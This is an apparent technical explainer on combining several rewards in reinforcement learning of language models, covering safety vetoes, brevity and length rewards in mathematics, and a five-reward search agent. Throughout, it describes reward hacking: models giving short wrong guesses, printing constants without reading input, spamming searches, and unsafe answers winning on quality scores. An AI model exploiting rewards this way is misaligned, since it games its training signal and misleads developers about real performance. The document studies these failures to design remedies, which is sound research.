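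Whatever caused the failures, the number of search-and-read steps per attempt in these runs jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma now saves the model and intervenes when that number reaches 1.5 times its normal level, though he calls the threshold a rule of thumb. His remedy for the reward itself is to make the secondary rewards conditional on correctness instead of treating them as equal to it.

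### Safety can still lose the vote

In the opening example, normalising each reward made the safe answer B the best, but it gave the unsafe answer D an advantage of +0.30 because D's quality score of 8 outweighed its safety failure. The safe but poor answer A got −0.30. Training on this group makes an unsafe answer more likely and a safe one less likely. Raising the weight on normalised safety above about 1.34 would fix this group, but adding more quality rewards would require an even higher weight.

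Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to look after simulated dementia patients in conversation. Its rewards covered progress on a care task such as taking medicine, respect for the patient, and the patient's state at the end. A separate judge flagged dangerous behaviour, for instance approving something unsafe or coercing a patient who was becoming more upset. They used GDPO as one of their baselines and tested every version on held-out scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader:

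| Training | Dialogues with a safety violation | Quality of care (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0.47 |
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with a safety veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| The full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

Normalising each reward reduced violations compared with GRPO, but about one dialogue in 13 still contained one. The baseline normalises the reward channels independently before adding them, which suggests that safety was one of those channels, though the description doesn't list them. If so, good care scores sometimes outweighed a violation, as in the example. The violations could also have other causes, such as a training judge that missed them.

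The veto removes safety from the sum. A conversation without a violation keeps its normal advantage, and one with a violation gets a fixed penalty of $-\lambda$ at every turn, however good the rest was. Song and colleagues write that any violating conversation then ranks below any clean one in its group, but this holds only if $\lambda$ is above 5, because their method adds five components that can each go as low as −1.

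The full method also replaces the usual normalisation with a *centred rank*. It sorts the rollouts on each reward and spaces their scores evenly from −1 to +1, with tied rollouts sharing the middle of their range. Song and colleagues adopted it because many of their rewards are zero for most rollouts. If three of four replies leave a patient's distress unchanged and one reduces it, ordinary normalisation penalises the three harmless replies with −0.5 and gives the fourth +1.5. Centred ranks shrink this penalty but do not remove it, although Song and colleagues say they avoid it. The three tied replies get −0.33 and the fourth +1, in the same proportion as before. The smaller scores still help, because a reward on which nearly all rollouts tie no longer produces the largest scores in the sum. In a group of 16, a lone exception gets 1 instead of 3.75. Replacing ordinary normalisation with ranks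 raised the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.77 and hardly changed the rate of violations.

The veto by itself lowered the quality of care slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to a more conservative policy, though the way they combine the veto with the ranking may contribute. On quality alone, the four answers in the opening example have centred ranks of −1, −0.33, +0.33 and +1. The veto replaces the last two with $-\lambda$ but leaves A and B with negative advantages, because they are still ranked against the unsafe answers. The update then discourages all four answers, including B, the one the developer would want. Ranking the safe answers only against each other would give B +1 and A −1.

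## Mathematics with a brevity reward: short answers that are wrong

Normalising each reward gives all of them the same influence on an update, but some are still much easier to earn than others. Writing a short answer is easier than solving a hard mathematics problem, so a model rewarded for both can learn to write short answers that are wrong. Three research teams described this failure in 2026. Their answer checkers and length measures worked as intended, so the failure came from how they combined the rewards.

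### Five training steps

Yuan and colleagues, who coined the term "shortcut lock-in", trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems. A response could earn up to 1 point on each of three rewards:

- **Accuracy.** The final answer matches the reference answer.
- **Format.** The response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block.
- **Length.** The response has at most 2,800 tokens. The reward falls steadily from there to zero at 3,000 tokens, the longest response the model could write.

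With equal weights, the total reward rose by more than a third in five training steps while accuracy fell by almost two-thirds:

| Average reward | Step 35 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (maximum 1) | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Format and length together (maximum 2) | 1.187 | 1.883 |
| Total | 1.445 | 1.973 |

Responses also became far shorter, although the length reward gave no more credit for 25 tokens than for 2,500. This is probably because long attempts are risky. If a response reaches 3,000 tokens before the model closes the answer block, it loses the format and length rewards and usually gives no answer. Before training, the model got only 26% of the possible length reward on AIME, a hard competition, so this must have happened often. A very short response avoids this risk and earns 2 points out of 3 even when it is wrong.

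After training with fixed weights, the model answered 37.5% of problems correctly on average across three benchmarks, down from 55.9% before training. In the same study, a rival method that gives more weight to whichever reward has recently improved most reached 51.2% accuracy and scored higher on all three rewards, so tidy, short responses didn't require such a large loss of accuracy. The fixed-weight policy therefore meets the test for a degenerate policy, because it gave up accuracy without scoring higher on the other rewards.

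### Why a short guess can outscore a solution

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a small mathematical model. For a given prompt, a policy can aim for brevity, aim for correctness, or do neither and earn nothing. The prompt has two properties:

- **Compatibility, η.** The chance that a response is both right and short, which is the same whether it aims for brevity or correctness.
- **Success rate, ρ.** The chance that a response aiming for correctness is right when it isn't also short.

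A response written for brevity is always short and is right with probability η. One written for correctness is short with probability η and right with probability η + (1 − η)ρ.

Li and colleagues prove that, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO always ends up aiming for brevity, even if the policy starts out mostly aiming for correctness. The theorem applies to any way of combining the two rewards that treats them alike, gives more for earning one than for earning neither, and never gives less for earning both than for earning one. An equal-weight sum meets all three conditions.

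With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, correctness seems to have every advantage:

| The response aims for | Right | Short | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Correctness | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

Aiming for brevity still earns more reward on average. One time in ten, either kind of response earns both rewards. The rest of the time, a response aiming for brevity always earns 1 point, while one aiming for correctness earns it only nine times in ten. The difference in average reward is (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09, so any chance of failing at the harder task is enough to make brevity the higher-scoring choice. If the developer valued correctness nine times as much as brevity, the correctness-seeking response would be worth 0.83 to them and the brevity-seeking one 0.19.

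The result depends heavily on the assumption that a solution is short exactly as often as a guess is right, but these rates need not match. If solutions were short 30% of the time instead of 10%, aiming for correctness would earn 1.21, more than guessing. In general, solving the problem earns more than guessing when it gains more in accuracy than it loses in brevity, which is likely under a generous length limit and unlikely under a strict one.

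The theorem also describes where training ends but not how long it takes to get there. It concerns the average update and leaves out GRPO's step limit and KL penalty. Li and colleagues computed the example above starting from a policy that aimed for correctness 45% of the time and for brevity 5% of the time. The share for correctness grew at first. Brevity reached 99% only after about 10,000 updates, and a real run might stop well before that.

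In their experiments with language models, the policies collapsed much sooner, within 500 training steps. The experiments used hard mathematics problems and gave 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. One test problem was to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone reasoned to the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on both rewards wrote an eight-token response that gave only the number 1.

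Here is how often the 4-billion-parameter models were right and short on a single attempt, with the plain sum of the two rates:

| Reward used in training | Right | Short | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.06 |
| Correctness only | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.70 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 20.7% | 100% | 1.21 |
| Correctness and brevity, weighted 9 to 1 | 20.0% | 100% | 1.20 |
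| Brevity rewarded only in right answers | 43.8% | 70.5% | 1.14 |

The model trained on the equal-weight sum has the highest sum in the table, so the failure in that run came from the objective rather than the optimiser. A team that compared this model with the untrained one could also mistake the run for a success, because accuracy had quadrupled. The untrained model scored so badly partly because its responses averaged 497 tokens and the researchers had capped them at 512. The collapse is visible only in comparison with a model trained on correctness alone.

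### Smaller weights on brevity

Training with correctness weighted 9 to 1 over brevity still produced nine-token guesses, even though that objective ranks the policies sensibly. It gives a score of 0.46 to the model in the last row of the table and 0.28 to 0.29 to the collapsed models.

The cause is probably that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between two total rewards. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and one of them is short, the short one has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38 each, whether the weight on brevity is 1 or 0.001. Groups with no right answer are common early in training. At the untrained model's 5% success rate, they make up about two-thirds of groups of eight, and more if some problems are harder than others.

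In Li and colleagues' mathematical model, with no overlap between the two rewards, the largest safe weight on brevity depends on how hard the prompt is. When ρ is 0.9, any weight smaller than the correctness weight is safe. When ρ is 0.5, the brevity weight has to be below about half or a third of the correctness weight, depending on where the policy starts. When ρ is 0.2, even a thousandth of the correctness weight can be too much. A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so one weight can't suit them all.

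Without the division, weights work as expected in this model, and correctness wins whenever brevity's relative weight is below ρ. The team trained language models without the division only at equal weights, where they also collapsed, so it is unknown whether a 9-to-1 weighting would have worked without it. Dropping the division may also cause other problems, since NVIDIA's tool-calling model never learned the required format without it.

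The researchers also tried a range of weights on a deliberately faulty reward, which gave credit for any negative final answer although only about 5% of the problems have one. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended with almost all answers negative and 2–3% of answers correct, compared with 31% for a model trained on correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed this. But a weight of 0.1 did no damage on the 4-billion-parameter model, so a weight tuned on one model could fail on the other.

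Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found a milder version of the same insensitivity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Overlong answers became clearly more common only at 0.25. An easy reward can reach its maximum even with a modest weight, so reducing the weight has little effect until it is too low for the reward to reach that maximum.

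The 4,000-token limit leaves room to solve most problems, and the NVIDIA models never collapsed. Under ordinary GRPO, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 50.2% while its share of overlong answers fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, which looks like a normal trade-off between accuracy and length.

Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%, still 10 points below the untrained model. These weights were a poor test of the idea because a response that is only correct earns 1.5, the same as a wrong one with perfect format and length, so the learning algorithm still couldn't distinguish between them.

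### Staying short after the reward has gone

Reducing the weight on brevity during training can come too late. Li and colleagues adapted the adjustable multipliers that Moskovitz and colleagues had used on GPT-2, and set a target of half the responses being short. Once the policy passed that target, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the rest of the run rewarded correctness alone. The 4-billion-parameter model still finished with nine-token responses and was no more accurate than the one trained on the plain sum of the rewards.

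This is the most direct evidence for lock-in, because the policy kept producing short guesses after the incentive for them had disappeared. When every rollout is a nine-token guess, the correctness reward can only reinforce lucky guesses over unlucky ones.

The adapted method was weaker than the original in one respect, because its multiplier could not go below zero. Moskovitz's most successful version allowed a negative multiplier, which would have pushed the policy back towards longer responses while it still produced some.

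Several other remedies failed with the 200-token limit. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept accuracy close to the untrained model's. Dropping the brevity reward from a random half of the groups made little difference. Normalising each reward separately, the central step in NVIDIA's GDPO, also left the 4-billion-parameter model with nine-token answers.

Yuan and colleagues got much better results with GDPO. With equal weights, it averaged 52.5% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for GRPO and 54.3% for PPO. The length limit in their study was 14 times as high, which may explain the better results, because a policy could meet it and still have room to solve most problems.

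### Weights that follow the lagging reward

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training goes on. It keeps a running average and spread for each reward and computes three factors from them:

- **Shortfall.** This is larger when a reward's average is below the average of all the rewards.
- **Volatility.** This is larger when a reward varies a lot relative to its average.
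- **Progress.** This is larger when a reward has stalled or is falling.

For reward $i$, with average $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and latest change $\Delta_i$, the weight is proportional to

$$\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\cdot\Big(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\cdot\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average over all the rewards, and softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth function that is always positive and grows with $z$. The constants $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ set how strongly each factor affects the weights. AMRP then scales the weights so that they average 1.

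At step 40 of the failed run, accuracy averaged 0.09 and, assuming an even split, format and length averaged 0.94 each. If all three are yes-or-no scores that have just stopped changing, the default constants (5 for $k_s$ and $k_p$, 1 for $\lambda$) give a shortfall factor of 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for the other two, and a volatility factor of 4.1 for accuracy and 1.25 for the others. The resulting weights are about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 each for format and length. A response that is only correct would then earn 2.87 and a tidy, short, wrong one 0.13, compared with 1 and 2 under equal weights.

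These weights can't help a group in which every answer is wrong, because GRPO's division magnifies the small remaining rewards again. AMRP has to shift the weights while the policy still gets some answers right, so it starts adjusting them from the first step.

The benchmark averages, in percent, were:

| Starting model | Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
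| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Untrained | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Fixed, equal | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | AMRP | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 71.0 |

On Qwen3-4B, AMRP produced the most accurate model, but its average score across accuracy, format and length is lower than that of the model that had lost a third of its accuracy. The average weights all three equally, as did the reward sum that caused the problem, so it is no better for choosing a finished model than for training one. Yuan and colleagues write that AMRP gives the best overall balance, which is true only for someone who cares much more about accuracy than about format and length, as most people with a mathematics problem probably do.

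The DeepSeek model's accuracy nearly doubled under fixed weights instead of falling, and AMRP added less than 3 points to that. The starting model had not been post-trained and solved only 8.5% of the problems, so it had little skill to lose.

The evidence that AMRP improves on the untrained Qwen model is weaker than the evidence that fixed weights make it worse. Fixed weights lowered the model's score by 14 points on a benchmark of 500 problems, a drop far too large to be chance. AMRP's 6-point gain on AIME amounts to about two problems, because the test has only 30 different ones. The researchers repeated each problem 32 times but always had the model pick its most probable next token, so the repeats add almost no information. Most of the results also come from a single training run. The default constants gave the best average accuracy in all four sweeps, which suggests that the researchers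 chose them using these benchmarks. However, even the worst setting they tried reached 54.5%, far above the 37.5% for fixed weights.

AMRP raises the weight of whichever reward lags, regardless of what the developer cares about. That worked well here because accuracy was lagging, and it also worked on a question-answering task with one reward for correctness and one for citing sources. Under fixed weights, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's citation score on one dataset rose from 39 to 72 while its correctness fell from 22 to 15. In one example, the retrieved documents named the right person, Rob Davies, and the model cited the relevant document, but its answer only described a government department. AMRP raised both scores, to 77 for citations and 65 for correctness.

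If citations had been the harder of the two, AMRP would have shifted the weight to them instead. Developers can add a fixed preference to the formula, but on the mathematics task, adding a preference for accuracy gave 60.2%, no better than the 60.7% without it.

### Rewarding brevity only in right answers

The alternative to adjusting the weights is gating, in which a response has to be right before its length counts. Liu and colleagues changed their length reward to give 1 point only if the response was within 4,000 tokens and its answer was correct. The totals then separate a right answer of any length from a wrong one:

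| Response | Sum | Reward only if right and short | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, long | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, short | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle rule gives no credit for a long correct solution, so it does not prevent the failure, although it seems strict enough to. When η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, aiming for brevity and aiming for correctness both earn 0.10 on average, so the reward does not favor learning to reason. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this rule did as badly as the plain sum.

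With GDPO, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME was 57.7% when the length reward was gated and 53.1% when it was independent. The untrained model scored 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3% with gating. AIME has only 30 problems, and the changes on the other four benchmarks were smaller, ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9.

Under ordinary GRPO, gating raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy fell by about a point on three of the other benchmarks. One would expect the extra length, because the gate gives no reward for brevity when every attempt at a problem is wrong, so nothing discourages the model from writing long answers to problems it can't solve. Gating may therefore not suit developers who need to limit the cost of hard questions.

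Gating also made the weight on length useful again. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, overlong answers became steadily more common. Without gating, their frequency had barely changed until the weight was very small.

Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With a main reward $R_{\text{main}}$ and secondary rewards $R_k$, all 0 or 1, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{main}}\cdot\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

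where each $\lambda_k$ sets how much a secondary reward adds to a response that has already earned the main one. With one secondary reward and $\lambda = 1$, which they used in their main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a right but long one 0.5 and a right, short one 1. These are exactly half the values of NVIDIA's gated sum, and GRPO's division removes the factor of two. The formula is therefore the same under GRPO. Li and colleagues add a proof, a wider set of tests and a method for picking the main reward.

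They prove that with correctness as the main reward, GRPO ends up always aiming for correctness, for any positive $\lambda$ and any ρ above zero, again provided that η is below 1. In the example, aiming for correctness earns 0.505 and aiming for brevity earns 0.10. The proof uses the same simplified setting as their theorem about sums, so the experiments matter more. They measured pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right:

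| Model | Reward used in training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Sum | 0.138 | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | TAG | 0.453 | 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sum | 0.220 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | TAG | 0.581 | 175 |

TAG kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by a third or more. The smaller model's single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4, so developers don't have to tune $\lambda$ carefully.

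The model still writes short wrong answers despite the gate. With TAG, 38.6% of the smaller model's responses were short and wrong, while only 11.4% of responses from the model trained on correctness alone were short at all, right or wrong. A short wrong answer gets no reward under TAG, but the reward for short right answers apparently made the model briefer on problems that needed longer responses. This probably explains why its single-attempt accuracy was 28.2% rather than 31.0%.

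TAG's advantage over a plain sum also varies with the model. On two Llama models with a 128-token limit, TAG reached 66% and 63% accuracy, compared with 77% for training on correctness alone. The larger Llama model trained on the plain sum learned to reason within 128 tokens, so it didn't collapse to bare guesses, and its accuracy stayed between 55% and 62%. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 512-token limit, the plain sum caused an early collapse to nine-token responses. The model partly recovered and finished at 57.9%, compared with 66.3% for TAG and 70.8% for training on correctness alone.

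A programming test gave a clearer result. A program earned one reward for passing all its tests and another for running in under 60 milliseconds. Trained on the sum of the two, the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write fast but wrong programs, including one that printed a constant without reading its input. Its pass@4 was 0.096. With TAG, pass@4 was 0.355, slightly above the 0.325 from training on correctness alone, and the programs also ran about 15% faster.

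### Choosing the main reward automatically

In mathematics, a developer knows that correctness matters most. When the choice is less obvious, Li and colleagues propose an automatic test. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and choose the reward whose copy moved least. They then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model. They reason that training on a reward with an easy exploit will push the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering with a bare number.

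The KL divergence is averaged over the trained copy's responses because those responses contain any new behaviour. The bare answers would hardly ever appear in a sample of the original model's responses. With the 4-billion-parameter model, averaging over the original model's responses gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have wrongly picked brevity, the reward with the lower divergence. Averaging over the trained copy's responses gave 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, and this measure picked correctness in all eight combinations of model and task with reported measurements.

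Dividing by response length matters just as much. The figures are averages per token, and a model trained only on brevity may write nine tokens where one trained on correctness writes hundreds. Multiplying by rough lengths of 9 and 300 tokens gives totals of about 38 for brevity and 300 for correctness. By these totals, the brevity model would have moved less, and the test would have chosen brevity. Li and colleagues describe the division as a way to make responses of different lengths comparable, which is reasonable, but in the brevity experiments the test seems to depend on it to make the right choice.

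The test can also go wrong when the original model already earns nearly all of a reward. Suppose a developer adds a reward for replying in the user's language, which the original model almost always does. Training on it alone would barely change the model, so the test would probably choose it as the main reward. Correctness and brevity would both become secondary rewards, and they would again be added together in any response written in the right language. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the model doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants. The test also requires an extra training run for every reward.

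TAG also needs a single main reward. A medical assistant has to be accurate and safe. If accuracy is the main reward and safety a secondary one with $\lambda = 1$, an accurate but unsafe answer gets a reward of 0.5, while a cautious answer with one wrong detail gets 0. Li and colleagues leave the case of several main goals to future work.

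## A search agent with five rewards: the score rises and accuracy falls

Anyone who reads a few responses from a mathematics model that answers with a bare number can see that it has stopped working the problems. Failure is harder to spot in an agent that searches, reads and answers from what it found, because its responses look thorough even when the answer is wrong. Verma trained such an agent, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that answers factual questions by searching a fixed index of Wikipedia.

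### From one reward to five

Verma first rewarded the agent only for a correct final answer. Accuracy climbed until about step 2,000 and then levelled off below that of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. The agent often answered from memory instead of searching, and a correct guess earned the same reward as an answer found in a document. Replacing the right-or-wrong score with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, made training steadier, but the agent mostly learned to guess better.

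He then added four rewards for how the agent behaved:

| Component | Effect on reward | What the code measured | What it was meant to discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Adds | F1 against the reference answer, from 0 to 1 | Wrong answers |
| Grounding | Adds | The answer's words against the retrieved passages | Answering from memory |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of tool calls or turns | Needless searching |
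| Redundancy | Subtracts | Similarity between queries | Repeating a search |
| Action validity | Subtracts | Malformed tool calls | Broken requests |

The total was a weighted sum,

$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A$$

where $G$, $C$, $D$ and $A$ are the last four components in the order of the table.

### Higher reward, fewer right answers

The training score and the agent's accuracy on held-out questions rose together early in the run but had diverged by step 1,000. *Exact match* is the share of answers that match the reference exactly, a stricter measure than the F1 used in training.

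| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving, number of queries under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, roughly one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Responses grew until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Verma had doubled the length limit |

Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot and produce answers that looked grounded. But the agent made roughly one query per question, which suggests it had instead learned to search once and answer from the first passage it found. That policy fits the reward better, because it gets most of the grounding reward and almost none of the cost penalty.

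Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question needs facts from several documents. A correct answer earns 1, grounding earns 0.4, and each search after the first subtracts 0.15. An agent that searches once is right 20% of the time and averages 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. One that searches three times is right 40% of the time but averages only 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so training favours the less accurate agent. Reducing the search penalty to 0.05 would reverse the order for this question, but not for a harder one where two more searches raise accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Verma argues, for the same reason, that new weights only move the exploit somewhere else.

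### What the second collapse rules out

The second collapse makes it very unlikely that the original length limit was the whole cause. Responses had started hitting that limit, and a limit that is too tight can make good attempts fail by cutting them off before the final answer. But the limit can't easily explain the earlier fall in accuracy, which came 300 steps before the responses grew out of control.

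Verma goes further and concludes that the root cause was the structure of the reward. The second collapse doesn't show that. He had changed the limit and kept the reward, but anything else that stayed the same could also be responsible.

The main alternative explanation is a loss of *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over next tokens. Reinforcement makes successful choices more probable, so entropy tends to fall. When it falls too far, the rollouts in a group become nearly identical and their advantages shrink towards zero. In one version of the search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and learning stalled.

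Verma's eventual remedy was Clip-Cov, which he adapted from other researchers' work. It finds tokens that the model already favours and that training is about to reinforce strongly, and excludes the most extreme 0.02% of them from the update. He later retested the plain sum of five rewards in a set of comparisons, presumably with Clip-Cov on. That run did not collapse, but its accuracy fell and it did worse than the version he finally chose.

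So the original run may contain two failures. The weighted sum explains well why accuracy fell while the score rose, but the collapse at step 1,302 probably also required some instability.

### A gate that opens with correctness

Verma's repair was to make the four behavioural components count only as far as the answer is right:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A\big)$$

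Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The factor in front of the bracket is the gate.

| F1 of the answer | Value of the gate | What a behavioural score of 0.4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.29 |

A completely wrong answer earns nothing, however carefully the agent searched. In the invented example, the agent that searches once now averages 0.26 and the one that searches three times averages 0.43, so training favours the more accurate agent.

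Trust-Anchored Gating, the method that worked on mathematics problems, needs a main reward of 0 or 1. Verma's version gives partial credit, which suits questions where an answer can be partly right. He also prefers the smooth form because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that shouldn't matter because GRPO uses the reward only as a number attached to a sampled response and never differentiates it. The sigmoid also has little effect. It varies only between 0.5 and 0.73 over the range of F1, so the gate is close to a fixed multiple of F1.

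Partial credit lets some behavioural reward through for answers that would fail the test. In a sample log entry from Verma, an answer beginning "Ouagadougou is the capital" has an F1 of 0.31 and an exact match of 0. The gate would be about 0.18.

The gate also switches off the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so the agent loses nothing by making twenty searches or sending broken requests. If large penalties push the bracket below about −1.37, a fully correct answer scores less than a wrong one.

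In a later chapter on agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends gating only some of the secondary rewards. Penalties for malformed, unsafe or repeated actions should apply whether or not the task succeeds. Progress rewards should depend on a check of the result, such as whether the form now contains the right values, because an agent rewarded just for filling in fields can keep filling them in without ever submitting the form. Efficiency rewards should still depend on the task succeeding.

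### When almost nothing is right

If an agent almost never gets an answer right, the gate blocks nearly all the secondary rewards. Suppose it is right 1% of the time, wrong answers score zero, and each group has eight rollouts. About 92% of groups then contain no right answer, so every rollout in them scores zero and the agent learns nothing from them. At a 20% success rate, the share of groups with no right answer falls to 17%.

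Verma says that gating, a remedy for reward hacking, can recreate this cold start. The search agent avoided it because F1 was above zero on enough rollouts. For harder tasks, he suggests training on worked examples first, giving more partial credit, or starting with easier questions. He also suggests a looser gate early in training, which would give the agent some guidance but again allow some of the reward hacking that the gate prevented. As a rule of thumb, he expects reinforcement learning to help on tasks that the starting model already solves 20% to 80% of the time.

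### Taking the extra rewards away

When Verma removed the behavioural rewards that had caused the trouble, the agent collapsed into spamming tool calls. It sent many more queries than the questions needed, some nearly identical, without answering more accurately. With no penalty for searching, an extra search occasionally helps and seldom lowers the reward.

That run was one of seven planned comparisons with the full gated reward:

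| What Verma changed | How far the run got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) only | He stopped it around step 600 | Collapsed, with tool-call spam |
| Five rewards in a plain sum | Finished | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gated reward without Clip-Cov | Finished | Survived, but accuracy swung up and down |
| Gate held constant | Finished | The worst of these first four, in his ranking |
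| No grounding reward | Ran out of memory around step 618 | Grounding "appears essential" |
| No cost penalty | Paused around step 250 | No conclusion |
| No redundancy penalty | Not started | – |

Verma says the cost penalty exists to prevent the spam, but the run that would have tested this stopped early, at step 250. The run that spammed had all four behavioural components removed, so any of them might have been preventing it.

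He explains the collapse of the correctness-only run by saying that a single reward stops guiding the model once it can't improve further in that direction, while several unrelated rewards are unlikely to all stop at once. This conflicts with his explanation of why normalising each reward separately failed on the same agent, which is that correctness, grounding and cost rise and fall together. A narrower explanation is enough, namely that F1 gives every rollout in a group the same score when all of them are fully correct, while the gated rewards still separate an efficient search from a wasteful one.

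A single reward doesn't always lead to collapse. Verma reports elsewhere that switching to F1 and making two changes to the training algorithm stopped an earlier correctness-only run from collapsing.

If the constant gate multiplies the behavioural terms by the same number for every answer, it is another weighted sum. Two weighted sums would then have given different results, which suggests that the weights matter more than Verma allows.

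### How far to trust these runs

This is one practitioner's record of one agent, and most of the results appear to come from single runs. Verma estimates that the standard deviation between repeated runs is about 5 percentage points, so by his formula it would take about 16 runs of each version to show a 5-point difference between them.

The fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is uncertain. Verma says he originally compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per benchmark. If these two figures come from tests of that size on six benchmarks, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, slightly more than the fall. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions would narrow that margin somewhat. Two larger evaluations of a later checkpoint, each with 500 questions per benchmark, measured average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma says he hasn't reconciled them.

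His published comparison with Search-R1 doesn't isolate the gate's contribution:

| Benchmark | Verma's 4B agent | Search-R1 3B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.1% | 58.7% |
| HotpotQA | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| Natural Questions | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| PopQA | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| MuSiQue | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Average | 28.2% | 33.9% |

Verma credits the gated reward for the wins. But in an earlier chapter he reports the same scores, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, for a run in which he had only rewritten the search tool's description. It isn't clear which change produced them. Another simple change, letting the agent take four turns per question, raised accuracy by about 15 points on questions that need several searches.

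I still expect a gate to beat a plain sum on a task like this, mostly because of the arithmetic and the controlled mathematics experiments on Trust-Anchored Gating. Verma's runs add a realistic example of the failure and an unusually frank list of what he didn't finish.

### Adding a second reward or multiplying by it

Verma's gate leaves the correctness reward intact and controls what is added to it. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the correctness reward by a reward for resembling human work. They want correct answers that also look like a person's, such as a bug fix that changes two lines instead of rewriting the program. They train a second model, a *discriminator*, alongside the policy to estimate the probability $D$ that a person wrote a given response. The reward is $D$ if the response passes its check and 0 if it doesn't.

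The average reward is then the share of responses that pass multiplied by the average $D$ of those that pass. A model can't make up for a failed response by making it look human, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. The discriminator also needs to learn only from correct responses. Damani and colleagues point out that the second factor must never be negative, or raising the pass rate could lower the reward. Large penalties cause the same problem inside Verma's gate.

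These invented scores compare three ways of combining the rewards for a bug fix:

| Fix | Passes tests | $D$ | Sum | Product | Verma's gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit, wrong | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete rewrite, right | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
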